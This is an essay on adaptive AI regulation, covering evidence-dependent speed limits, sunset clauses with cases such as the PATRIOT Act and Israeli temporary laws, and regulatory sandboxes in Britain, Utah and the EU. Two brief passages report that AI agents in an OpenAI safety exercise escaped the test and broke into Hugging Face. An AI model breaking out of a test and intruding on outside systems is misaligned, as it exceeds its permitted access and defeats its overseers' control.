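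### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in a model where a company learns about a technology both by scaling it up, which is irreversible, and by waiting. The company may know more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures much of the gain if things go well or escapes part of the harm if they don't.

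Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, under which the regulator caps how far a company may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Suppose a regulator lets a company run 10,000 AI agents this quarter. If audits find no serious problems, the cap rises to 30,000 next quarter; otherwise it stays at 10,000. The company can always run fewer agents, and it pays no tax on agents within the cap.

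The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself, using only what it already knows, so it does not have to find out what else the company knows. If a company that likes risk stays below the cap, it must have found a reason for caution, and that reason applies even more strongly to the rest of society. If the company wants to exceed the cap, the regulator cannot tell whether it has good news or is just willing to gamble, so the regulator keeps the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk.

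They also prove that the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that is "time-consistent", meaning the regulator never has reason to replace it. A government may be tempted to break a promise to end a failed measure, but a regulator with an adaptive speed limit doesn't need to make such a promise, because setting the cap according to the evidence is in its interest at every stage.

The proof assumes that the regulator wants what society wants. A real regulator might raise the cap because a company lobbied for it, or refuse to raise it for fear of blame. The model also assumes that the technology is either good or bad and that the regulator and the company start with the same estimate of which it is. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them.

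They also doubt that the time for limits has come. They think in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have since taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They dated that version of the article 2 June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator using their policy would have had to decide whether the break-in was serious enough to keep the cap low.

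A speed limit on AI progress helps only if people use the extra time to learn about the technology or make it safer. Gan separates the danger of running today's models from the danger of developing stronger ones. Spreading the same advance over more months prolongs the danger from existing models and does not by itself reduce the danger from new ones.

### Probabilities and regulators in the real world

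All of these models need probabilities, and under deep uncertainty people cannot agree on them. In the two-period example with nothing recoverable, someone who puts the chance of serious harm at 50% should act early if D is above 10, while someone who puts it at 10% should act early only if D is above 90. If D is 40, they will reach opposite conclusions even though both have applied the theory correctly. The OECD acknowledges that the probabilities of climate catastrophes are largely unknown and says that waiting may help reveal them, but leaves open how much of the problem option theory can handle.

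Officials can still use the formulas to check how much their disagreement matters. Take a reporting duty that costs 1 and is 80% recoverable. Acting early is worthwhile if D is above 0.2 at even odds, 1.8 at a 10% chance and 19.8 at a 1% chance. If most people think that a serious harm would cost at least 20 before a later rule could take effect, they can agree on the reporting duty without agreeing on which of these probabilities is right. A licensing system that costs 100 and is only 20% recoverable would need a D above 80 at even odds and 7,920 at a 1% chance, so the decision to adopt it early depends heavily on which probability officials accept.

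The few estimates of quasi-option value vary widely. In a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests, described by the OECD, quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what people would pay for the clean-up. Neither result is strong evidence about AI, but together they suggest that a government should not assume that the value of waiting is large.

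The simpler models also treat the government as one rational decision-maker that bears all the costs and gets all the benefits, but one body may start a trial, another may pay for it and a third may have to end it. Spitzer and Talley (2014), in *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*, study American financial regulation, where judges can review regulators' rules. Judges have been sceptical when an agency counts what it would learn from a provisional rule as one of the rule's benefits. Spitzer and Talley find no principled reason to exclude that benefit, but their model suggests that regulators are too eager to experiment and judges are too reluctant to let them.

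The two-period example shows how an agency could act too early. If the rule costs society 10 but the agency pays only 2 of that, an agency that ignores the rest will act early whenever D is above 2, although society would want it to wait unless D were above 10. A legislator who expects to be blamed for a failed rule, but not for a harm that nobody foresaw, is biased toward waiting too long.

Companies also respond to the government's choice. An AI company that expects a rule next year has reason to sign up as many customers as it can before then, so that the rule will be more expensive and less popular. If a government announces it will wait, the same rule may therefore cost 20 by the time it is ready to act. In Pindyck's model, by contrast, a government's decision to wait does not make pollution accumulate faster.

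## Sunset clauses and whether temporary rules end

In the two-period example, a government that repeals useless rules only half the time loses half the benefit of recovering their costs. Sunset clauses are the usual answer, because a government doesn't have to find the votes to repeal a rule that ends by itself. English parliaments were writing expiry dates into statutes by 1500, so there is a long record of how such clauses work.

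### How an expiry date shifts the burden

A full sunset clause has an expiry date, a review beforehand, a vote on renewal, and automatic expiry if the vote fails or is never held. Many clauses leave out the review.

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if legislators do nothing. The difference is large because passing any law is hard. When the first US Congress debated a tax on imports, Representative Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block repeal. If a law has an expiry date, the president or either house can end it by refusing to renew it.

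Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 50% chance of wanting to end a useless rule, independently of one another. Leaving aside veto overrides, the chance that they repeal it is 0.5³, or 12.5%. With a sunset clause, the rule survives only if all three want to keep it, so the chance that it ends is 87.5%. But a sunset clause also makes useful rules more likely to end. If each of the three has a 90% chance of wanting to keep a useful rule, it still lapses about 27% of the time.

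A sunset clause therefore suits a government that expects to drop most of its measures. If it starts 40 and four are worth keeping, it needs 36 repeals when the measures are permanent but only four renewals when they are temporary. If 36 are worth keeping, it needs 36 renewals instead of four repeals, and sunsets use up legislative time for little benefit.

Legislators can also make renewal depend on evidence. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, describe two kinds of conditional sunset, neither of which is common yet. In the first, the law lapses unless an evaluation shows that it works, and even then legislators must vote to renew it. In the second, a favourable evaluation keeps the law in force automatically. The second kind protects a useful law from deadlock but gives the evaluator much more power, so companies and campaigners would have more reason to pressure the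 evaluator.

### Sunsets on laws, agencies and rules

An expiry date can apply to a statute, an agency, or the detailed rules an agency writes. Evidence about one doesn't easily apply to the others.

Agency sunsets spread in the United States after Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976, and by 1982 thirty-six states had enacted some form of sunset review. But a 1990 survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney found that twelve states had stopped the reviews, citing the cost, heavy lobbying and fewer agency closures than people had hoped for.

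Texas has had a sunset law since 1977. Most state agencies expire on a set date, usually 12 years away, unless the legislature renews them. Before that date, a commission made up mainly of legislators studies the agency and recommends changes. An agency that is not renewed gets a year to wind down. Texas has abolished or merged dozens of agencies under this law, but a closed agency's rules often remain in place because legislators give its work to another office.

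Under a 2003 Australian law, regulations and similar instruments expire after ten years unless the government exempts them or defers the date. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) reports that an official review found the system effective overall. Ten years may be a reasonable term for a rule about fishing licences, but it may be too long for AI, since a rule written in 2016 for the systems of that time would only now be coming up for renewal.

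Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, who compared American states using about 60 years of data, report the most favourable figures for sunset laws. Quandt writes in a summary for the Archbridge Institute, a think tank, that real GDP per person was about 27% (roughly $9,000) higher within ten years in states that adopted these laws. The gains tapered off after about five years. Jones and Quandt suggest that the first reviews cleared out a backlog of low-value agencies and that the remaining agencies then learned how to pass reviews.

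An effect of 27% is too large to take at face value, because it implies an extra 2.4 percentage points of growth every year for a decade, which is more than the usual annual growth in American income per person. The estimate became much smaller when Jones and Quandt excluded states that had no good match for comparison, and some groups of adopting states showed no gain or a loss. Only four states had adopted sunsets on rules, the kind closest to what an AI regulator would need. Of these, Tennessee stood out, with an estimated gain of about $3,000 per person. The portfolio strategy also requires useless rules to end, and a rise in income does not show that they did.

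### Whether temporary laws expire

Israel provides a more direct test. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) describes a multi-method study of how the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, has used temporary laws. These laws rose from 3.49% of all legislation in the first Knesset, elected in 1949, to 15.41% in the nineteenth, which sat until 2015. Most of the temporary laws in the study expired, contrary to the common belief that legislatures nearly always renew them. Bar-Siman-Tov concludes that sunsets may be a useful way to end policies.

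A temporary law can expire without anyone having reviewed it and decided that it failed. Israel's first temporary law, in 1949, let the Speaker of the Knesset exercise the president's powers while the president was abroad. Once the trip was over, nobody had a reason to renew it. Bar-Siman-Tov found that the Knesset's use of temporary laws bore little resemblance to the theory that they are a tool for experimenting and learning.

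Molloy and colleagues cite an international study by the political scientist John Finn, who found that temporary counter-terrorism laws, by contrast, very rarely expire. A security service that uses a power every day will argue for keeping it, and legislators may fear the blame if an attack follows its removal. The Israeli average is therefore a weak predictor of whether a particular measure will end. An AI pilot with a small budget and few users might lapse without objection, but a monitoring power that an intelligence agency depends on probably would not.

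Legislatures often review temporary laws poorly before renewing them. In 2003, only four members of the House of Lords spoke in a debate on renewing Britain's power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely, and one of them was the minister proposing the renewal. In 2006, 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted suspects' movements. A Commons committee later took 32 minutes to consider extending the successor law for five years. Molloy and colleagues conclude that whether a sunset clause is worth having depends more on the review than on the expiry date.

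### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, giving the government wide new surveillance powers. Under a sunset clause, sixteen sections of the act were due to expire at the end of 2005.

| Date | What Congress did |
| --- | --- |
| Late 2005 | Extended the expiring sections for a short time while it argued about them |
| March 2006 | Made fourteen of the sixteen permanent and renewed the other two until the end of 2009 |
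| 2009 to 2011 | Passed three short extensions, then one lasting until June 2015 |
| June 2015 | Let the remaining powers lapse, then restored them within days in the USA FREEDOM Act, with new limits |
| Late 2019 | Extended them until March 2020 |
| March 2020 | Let them lapse when the House and the Senate failed to agree on a renewal |

Congress let two of the sixteen sections lapse, more than fourteen years after their original expiry date. It had removed the expiry dates from the other fourteen at the first full renewal. The act still let officials use the two lapsed sections in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

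The deadlines did give critics some influence. In 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the government had used one of the two sections to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When that section came up for renewal in 2015, its supporters had to accept an end to the bulk collection. But Congress learned about the programme from a leak, and the earlier renewals had not made it public. The legal scholar Emily Berman, whom Molloy and colleagues quote, found that Congress relied on incomplete and sometimes misleading information when it debated counter-terrorism laws, partly because it had not asked for better information.

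Gersen examined the act together with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which committed the federal government to sharing insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. A short programme made sense because nobody could estimate the chance or cost of another attack. But private insurance had already begun to recover by the time the insurance act passed. Insurers also told Congress that terrorism, unlike natural disasters, was uniquely hard to insure, although they had lobbied for similar federal help with natural disasters in the 1990s.

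Lobbyists were no more honest in this case, although in theory a temporary law should make them so, because they will need to persuade the same legislators again. Congress did narrow the insurance programme when it renewed it in 2005. It raised the size of loss that would trigger federal payments and set another expiry date. Gersen calls the performance of temporary legislation in these cases "somewhat mixed" but still thinks it should be the normal response to a newly recognised risk.

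Gersen also points out that a temporary rule may not show how people would behave under a permanent one. Insurers who expected federal help to end in three years might have behaved differently from insurers who expected it to last. Similarly, an AI company might hire a contractor to fill in the forms if a reporting duty lasted one year, but build a proper system for detecting accidents if the duty were permanent. The trial would then underestimate what a permanent rule could achieve.

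### Whether a sunset makes a law easier to pass

If an expiry date reassures opponents, it should help a government start more measures. Underhill and Ayres cite a study by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of 1,025 randomly chosen bills from the US Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 31% of the bills had a time limit, and 13% of those became law, compared with 5% of the permanent bills. Using a statistical model, Fagan and Bilgel estimated that adding a sunset clause raised a bill's chance of passing by about 60%.

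Bills with time limits may differ from others in ways that are hard to adjust for, so Underhill and Ayres randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read about a law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The law had no sunset, an ordinary sunset or a conditional one, and its content was liberal, conservative or neutral. Sunsets did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones.

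Underhill and Ayres warn that frequent use of sunsets could push legislation in a conservative direction. They studied members of the public, and legislators who bargain over a bill's text may react differently. But a government that hopes expiry dates will win over opponents of AI rules should not assume both sides will respond equally.

An expiry date can also make legislators less careful. Bar-Siman-Tov told the Israeli news site Shomrim that some Knesset members said outright they would oppose a law if it were permanent but support it if it were temporary. Kotler Hadari (2020), in *The political turmoil*, reports that 50 of the 74 laws passed in the first eight months of the Knesset elected in 2020 were temporary, many of them responses to the coronavirus. Researchers there also found 68 temporary laws whose wording left it unclear when they would end. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, in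 *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, argue that legislators should not make a law temporary just to overcome opposition.

The danger is that legislators who accepted a measure because it was temporary will renew it because they have become used to it. In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020) tested this with three survey experiments that asked Jewish Israelis whether security officers should be allowed to use physical means when interrogating terrorism suspects.

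In the first experiment, which had 1,206 participants, 59.2% approved the policy when Motsenok and colleagues described it as new, compared with 74.8% when they described it as already in force. Approval was similar whether they said it had been in force for six months or five years. Participants were not told whether the policy had worked. Some may reasonably have assumed that a government would only propose extending a policy that had been useful, but a review is supposed to check that assumption.

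Making a new policy temporary had little effect on approval when participants saw only one version. When participants could choose between rejection, permanent approval and several temporary periods, 43.8% chose a temporary period and 17.5% chose permanent approval. In each of the first two experiments, about 11% of those who had refused a policy accepted a version that would last less time.

An interrogation policy arouses stronger feelings than most AI rules, so the exact figures may not apply to them. But if merely being in force adds around 16 percentage points to a measure's support, a renewal vote is a weak test of its merits. A measure that only 40% of legislators would adopt from scratch could win renewal with 56%, even if they had learned nothing from the trial.

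### Renewal by habit and lapse by accident

Israel repeatedly renewed a temporary rule that let security guards take their work guns home after their shifts, without evidence of its effects. By 2020, public security ministers had been extending the rule for five years, without needing the Knesset's approval. A coalition of campaign groups asked the High Court to cancel it, arguing that guns kept at home endangered women and that the state had renewed the rule without collecting data on its effects. Justice Menachem Mazuz asked the state's lawyer, "How long does a temporary provision remain temporary?" The rule may have both prevented some attacks and endangered families, but without data, the minister could not know whether it was useful.

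Texas came close to the opposite failure in 2019. Legislators planned to close the State Board of Plumbing Examiners and transfer its work to a larger licensing agency, but the bill failed at the end of the session. The board and the state's plumbing licensing system were then due to end, although few people had called for an end to licensing. Governor Greg Abbott used emergency powers dating from Hurricane Harvey in 2017 to keep the board open until 2021.

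A temporary law can lapse by accident or because legislators decide to let it go. The 2004 expiry of Congress's ten-year ban on certain assault weapons was not accidental. Legislators had proposals to make the ban permanent and did not pass them, its supporters knew the date was coming, and its opponents wanted it to end.

Accidental lapses are usually easier to repair than habitual renewals. Plumbers noticed the problem in Texas immediately, and Congress restored the surveillance powers within days in 2015. A pointless renewal may attract no attention, and the rule's burdens continue until the next expiry date. A lapse could be harder to repair if an AI rule were the only thing restraining a dangerous system, since a developer might release the system's weights during the gap. A gap of a few weeks in a reporting duty would probably do little harm.

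### Whether AI rules change without sunsets

Governments have recently changed AI rules without being prompted by an expiry date, which might suggest that such dates are unnecessary. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. In August 2025, before any company had to comply, the legislature postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026.

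The European Union postponed most duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by 16 months, to December 2027. It postponed those for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2028.

These changes show that an AI statute can be less fixed than it looks, but they aren't pruning, because the duties have never applied, so nobody can review how well they work. The late technical standards were a good reason to give companies more time, but they aren't evidence of whether the duties will prevent discrimination or dangerous mistakes. Companies that prepared for the original date also don't get their money back when it is postponed, and they may prepare later next time.

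President Trump revoked the Biden executive order on AI after winning an election. Whether rules are removed this way depends on who wins, and a new government may discard useful measures along with useless ones.

The rules that governments changed were also prominent and potentially expensive, so companies had strong reasons to lobby against them. A portfolio would consist mostly of small, cheap measures. If a reporting form takes each company two days a year, no company would spend much money campaigning for its repeal, even if the form is useless. Light measures may therefore need sunset clauses more than heavy ones.

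A few AI measures have expiry dates. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, took effect in May 2024 and was due to expire after one year. In 2025 the legislature extended it until July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty so that it applies mainly when a customer asks or when the conversation is sensitive, such as one involving medical or financial advice. Utah thus used the first deadline to keep the law but reduce its burden, which is roughly what advocates of pruning hope for. This single renewal doesn't show whether the state would let the law expire if it proved useless.

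Expiry dates can also limit deregulation. The draft federal bill of June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for only three years. The European Union's AI Act relies instead on scheduled reviews, after which its duties continue unless legislators change them.

### When a sunset makes a measure reversible

The evidence supports sunset clauses under fairly demanding conditions. The most basic is that the measure must end unless the legislature votes to keep it. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 was due to expire after two years, but it also let ministers postpone the expiry of individual provisions by regulation. If the agency that runs an AI measure or a minister acting alone can extend it, its supporters don't have to persuade the legislature to renew it.

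A sunset clause should also give its expiry as a calendar date, so that people can easily tell when it ends. Canada's Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 set several powers to expire at the end of the fifteenth sitting day of Parliament after 31 December 2006. Molloy and colleagues criticise this because few people outside Parliament could work out when that would be.

Legislators should vote on each measure separately. When Congress renewed sixteen surveillance powers together, a member who objected to one had to weigh that objection against losing the rest. Legislators who had to renew ten AI measures together could end up keeping nine useless rules to save one useful accident-reporting duty.

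Legislators need time to study the evidence before they vote on renewing a temporary law, but Bar-Siman-Tov told Shomrim that Knesset members sometimes receive the data on the morning of the debate. He and his colleagues want every temporary law to include a duty to measure its effects and report them to parliament. For a two-year AI measure, an independent evaluator might start collecting data on the first day and publish the results after 18 months. The evaluator should compare the measure with having no rule at all, because legislators seem to favour whatever is already in force.

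To prevent accidental lapses, the law could allow a single extension of 90 days if the legislature has not voted by the expiry date. It would need to forbid a second extension, or short extensions could accumulate as they did under the PATRIOT Act. Texas's one-year wind-down for agencies similarly gives legislators time to notice a mistake and officials time to transfer work they still need to do.

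The legislature also needs time to review expiring measures. If a government starts forty measures with two-year terms, twenty come up for a decision each year on average. Even if the legislature renews only two, it must read all twenty evaluations to choose the right ones. Spreading the expiry dates across the year would help. If legislators can seriously examine only ten measures a year, renewal will depend mainly on which measures have the best lobbyists, so the government should start fewer measures or give them longer terms.

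Even a reliable expiry date makes a measure reversible only in law. To make it reversible in practice, the government would also have to keep initial compliance costs low and plan for the measure's end, for example by requiring the regulator to delete company secrets it no longer needs.

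## Regulatory sandboxes and what regulators learn from them

A government can also keep a measure easy to undo by trying it on only a few companies. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected companies test products under supervision for a limited time, with relaxed or tailored rules. If the trial goes badly, few customers need compensation and few companies have reorganised around the rules. More than fifty countries have opened sandboxes for financial technology, or fintech, and several governments now want them for AI.

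Supporters hope that sandboxes will help new companies and help regulators learn which rules they need. The portfolio strategy depends on this learning, because without it a trial subsidizes a company but doesn't help regulators decide whether to keep, change or drop a rule.

### How a sandbox works

The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), announced the first sandbox in 2015. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) describes its four steps as application, selection, testing and exit. The FCA selects firms that offer a genuine innovation, would benefit British consumers and need the regulator's help. Firms must also have a well-developed testing plan and enough safeguards to protect customers and compensate them if something goes wrong.

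Suppose a start-up has built an AI agent that moves people's savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. Ordinary rules might require the start-up to get a full licence before serving anyone. In a sandbox, the regulator could authorise it to serve 2,000 customers with up to £1,000 each. The start-up would have to refund any money the agent lost, and an official could stop the test. A case officer would help design the trial and explain which rules applied. The start-up would report regularly on the agent's performance and, after six months, submit a final report and leave the sandbox. Many firms apply for permanent authorisation after leaving.

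The company may need nothing more. But for the trial to change a rule, someone must also report the results to the people who write the rules, and the FCA's four steps don't include this. For example, the savings trial might show that customers ignored a risk warning required by law, and an official could then recommend a different one.

### Testing before release

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) work out when a regulator should require a trial. In their model, a developer wants to release an AI product that may harm people who don't use it. The developer thinks the product is less dangerous than the regulator does, but the regulator doesn't know how much their views differ.

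Taxes work badly in this situation. If the government makes the developer pay for damage after it happens, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too much. If the government instead charges in advance, it has to adjust the tax for the developer's optimism, so the developer has a reason to pretend to be worried.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that the regulator can do better by limiting the number of users. The regulator first either allows full release or orders a trial of a fixed size. After a trial, it either allows full release or makes the developer withdraw the product, based on the results. An optimistic developer will always sell to as many people as the limit allows, so the regulator can choose the right limit without knowing what the developer believes. The policy also works when the developer is too small to pay for all the damage it might cause.

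The best number of trial users is

κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ.

Here N is the population and κ is the number of trial users at which the regulator is certain to learn something. With a smaller number m, the chance of learning is (m/κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. If the trial period and the later period count equally, Λ is the expected gain per person from an informed decision later, divided by the expected loss per trial user now.

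The table assumes a population of one million, an α of ½, and a product that brings society a gain of 1 per user if it is harmless and a loss of 1.5 per user if it is harmful. The product has an 80% chance of being harmful, so releasing it immediately would lose an average of 1 per user. A regulator that knew whether the product was harmful would release it only if it was harmless, for an average gain of 0.2 per person, so Λ is 0.2.

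| Users needed to be certain of learning | Best size of trial | Chance that the trial gives an answer | Expected net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100,000 |
| 200,000 | 50,000 | 50% | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 10,000 |

If the harm is not certain to show until everybody uses the product, the regulator should run a small trial, from which it will probably learn nothing. If it learns nothing, it would keep the product off the market because its original estimate had not changed.

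In this model, the regulator should run trials only for products that it expects to do more harm than good. If the expected benefits are larger, the best policy is to let everyone use the product immediately and withdraw it later if it proves harmful. The FCA, by contrast, selects products that it thinks will benefit consumers. That approach is better suited to helping promising companies than to investigating dangerous products.

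### A fee and a hard cap

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a company that learns privately about a technology while developing it. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, or how quickly. They prove that a fixed fee combined with a hard cap on development gives the regulator the best worst-case result.

The company pays the same fee however far it develops the technology, so each further step up to the cap is untaxed. The company will stop early if it discovers bad news. A tax on every step could also make it stop when continuing would benefit the public.

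Let U(L) be what the company expects to gain by developing the technology to level L, and V(L) what the public expects to gain, apart from the fee. The regulator caps development at the level L that maximises [U(L) − U(0)] + V(L), and charges a fee of U(L) − U(0), the company's whole expected gain. The company still takes part, because anything it learns along the way can only improve its decisions.

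Suppose a company running L thousand AI agents expects to gain 6L − L²/2 million dollars, and the public expects to gain 2L − L²/2 million. The company would like to run 6,000 agents, and the public would do best with 2,000. The formula gives a cap of 4,000 and a fee of $16 million. With 4,000 agents the public gains nothing except the fee, so the cap is that high only because the regulator values the money. If it gave the money no weight, it would set the cap at 2,000.

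The cap matters because a company can grow more confident just because no disaster has happened yet. Suppose there is an even chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would cause a visible accident in 20% of quarters. After eight quarters without an accident, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 14%. A company that expands once that chance is below 20% would wait only seven accident-free quarters, while a public that wants it below 5% would wait fourteen. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism" and show that, under many policies without a hard cap, the resulting losses can grow without limit.

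### When the trial itself does the damage

Guerreiro and colleagues' policy works only if the regulator can withdraw the product after the trial. Otherwise, it has to allow or forbid the product based on what it already believes. In the example with one million people, it would forbid the product and give up a 20% chance of something useful.

The model also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, but not for an AI system that can break into computers, since a single trial user could attack millions of people. AI agents can also escape the limits of a test, as they did when agents in OpenAI's safety exercise broke into Hugging Face.

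Delayed harm can also bias a trial. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a product is, on average, as harmful in the short run as in the long run, so that a trial may be inaccurate but isn't biased. They also mention experiments suggesting that people who rely on language models may neglect the long-run effects on their memory. If a harm like that takes years to develop, the product will look better in a six-month trial than it is. Adding more users to the trial would not correct this bias.

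Koh and Sanguanmoo account for irreversibility by assuming that nobody can undo research, just as people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. Their cap can therefore only prevent further development. The regulator has to choose the cap from what it expects at the start, and if it sets the cap too high, the damage may happen before it can correct the mistake. If even a little development could be disastrous enough to outweigh all the benefits, the formula gives a cap of zero, which is a ban.

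### What the British sandbox did for companies

The best evidence on real sandboxes comes from the one run by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which accepted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. Most were small companies in banking, payments, investment, lending and insurance.

Cornelli and colleagues studied how much money British fintech companies raised from 2014 to mid-2019. They compared firms that had entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later, and separately with firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location and the gender of the chief executive. In both comparisons, firms that entered raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000, than they otherwise would have. The FCA did not choose firms at random, but early and late entrants had followed similar funding trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that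 the sandbox caused the difference.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, adds that entering a sandbox increased a firm's chance of raising capital by half. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

The gains were largest for small and young firms, which investors know least about, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, probably because they needed less help from a case officer. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that the sandbox gave investors a sign of a firm's quality and reduced the cost and uncertainty of dealing with regulation.

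The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after a firm entered, and after a year it was small and no longer statistically significant. Since a trial lasts six months, investors mostly responded before the final results existed. They seem to have valued the FCA's decision to accept a firm more than anything the trial revealed.

Other companies may have benefited too. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) found that after one start-up joined the British sandbox, more start-ups entered its industry and the others in that industry raised more money. This makes it less likely that sandbox firms took funding from their competitors. But in a student thesis, Ojeda Plasencia (2023) found that sandboxes had no significant effect on fintech companies' outside equity funding between 2013 and 2021. The British study is more convincing because it follows individual firms, though its results may not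 apply to every country that has copied the sandbox.

### What the regulator learned

None of these studies measures whether the FCA wrote better rules. Cornelli and colleagues say that a sandbox lets regulators identify new risks and adapt their rules quickly, but they studied companies' finances and did not test this claim. They also considered it too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability.

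The FCA published its own report on what it had learned. According to the legal news service Out-Law, the FCA said that at least 40% of the firms that completed tests in the first round had received investment during or after them. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have received it anyway. One firm told the FCA that regular contact with officials had helped it develop more rigorous policies. The firm benefited, but this doesn't show that the FCA learned anything from the firm.

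The design of the FCA's sandbox also limits what the regulator can learn. Each group has about 25 firms from several parts of finance, so it might include only five in lending, all testing different products. If a trial fails, officials can't easily tell whether the product, the firm or the rule was at fault. The FCA also admits only firms with good safeguards, so a trial may show how a rule works for careful firms but miss what careless ones would do.

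A regulator could learn more by deciding what it wants to know before it selects the firms. The FCA might ask whether customers understand automated investment advice, admit ten firms that offer it, and have each firm show half its customers a different warning. It could then publish the results and say whether it will change its rules. Under the portfolio strategy, a regulator would drop a sandbox that produced no such decisions after several rounds.

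### Utah and the European Union

Utah's Office of AI Policy lets companies test new AI products under customised state oversight while officials study where the state may need more rules. Banta (2026) reported in September, in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*, that the state's lawmakers expected to write new AI regulations. Utah's programme is therefore aimed more at regulatory learning than the British sandbox, which emphasises attracting investment.

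It is still unknown whether the trials will change those regulations. Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots in 2025, after the office studied the subject. But the office had been open for less than a year, so the law was probably based more on research and consultation than on results from a completed trial. Legislators might have learned just as much by interviewing therapists and patients. To show that trials add to what it learns from research and consultation, the office would have to name a rule it recommended, changed or abandoned because of what happened in a trial.

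The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to have an AI sandbox. A company that follows its agreed testing plan in good faith cannot be fined under the act but must still pay for any damage it causes. The national authority writes an exit report, which the company can use to help show that it complies with the law. Authorities must also report each year to the EU's AI Office and to a board of national regulators, so the act provides a way for results to reach people who can change the rules.

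Many of these results will come late. The recent amendments to the AI Act postponed the deadline for national sandboxes to 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. A six-month trial starting that day would end two months after the postponed rules for most high-risk uses of AI take effect in December 2027. Regulators could still learn something in time from sandboxes that open earlier, or from trials of AI built into regulated products, for which the rules start eight months later.

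The amendments also let the AI Office set up an EU-wide sandbox. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that start-ups and other smaller companies will have priority. This helps the companies that can least afford lawyers, but the AI Office may learn less about the most powerful models, which mostly come from large developers.

### Waivers and deregulation in Congress

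American proposals rely more heavily on exempting companies from existing rules. Under the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, an AI company could ask the federal government to waive or modify a regulation that hindered its work. Each waiver would last two years, and the government could renew it for up to ten years in total.

*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. Cruz replies that a sandbox is not a free pass. The bill would require companies to agree to reduce the risks to health and consumers, and Congress would receive annual reports that could help it decide which rules to change permanently.

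Financial bills have led to similar disputes. In December 2025, 64 advocacy groups opposed a House bill that would let financial firms using AI request waivers from civil rights, consumer and investor protection laws (NCLC, *AI sandbox bill would lead to lending discrimination*, 2025). In 2026, senators included "AI Innovation Labs" in the CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about cryptocurrency. In response, 78 organisations protested that the labs would let financial firms use AI without supervision or enforcement (Americans for Financial Reform, *Letters to Congress*, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America objected that a firm could seek an exemption merely by stating that it was a small business testing something innovative (*CFA Letter to Congress Opposing "AI Sandbox" Provision in CLARITY Act*, 2026).

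PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that the 78 organisations opposing the proposal want companies to keep developing AI in finance under existing law. Their strongest objection is to the lack of supervision. An FCA trial replaces some ordinary requirements with closer monitoring. If a government removes the requirements without adding the monitoring, customers lose protection and officials learn very little.

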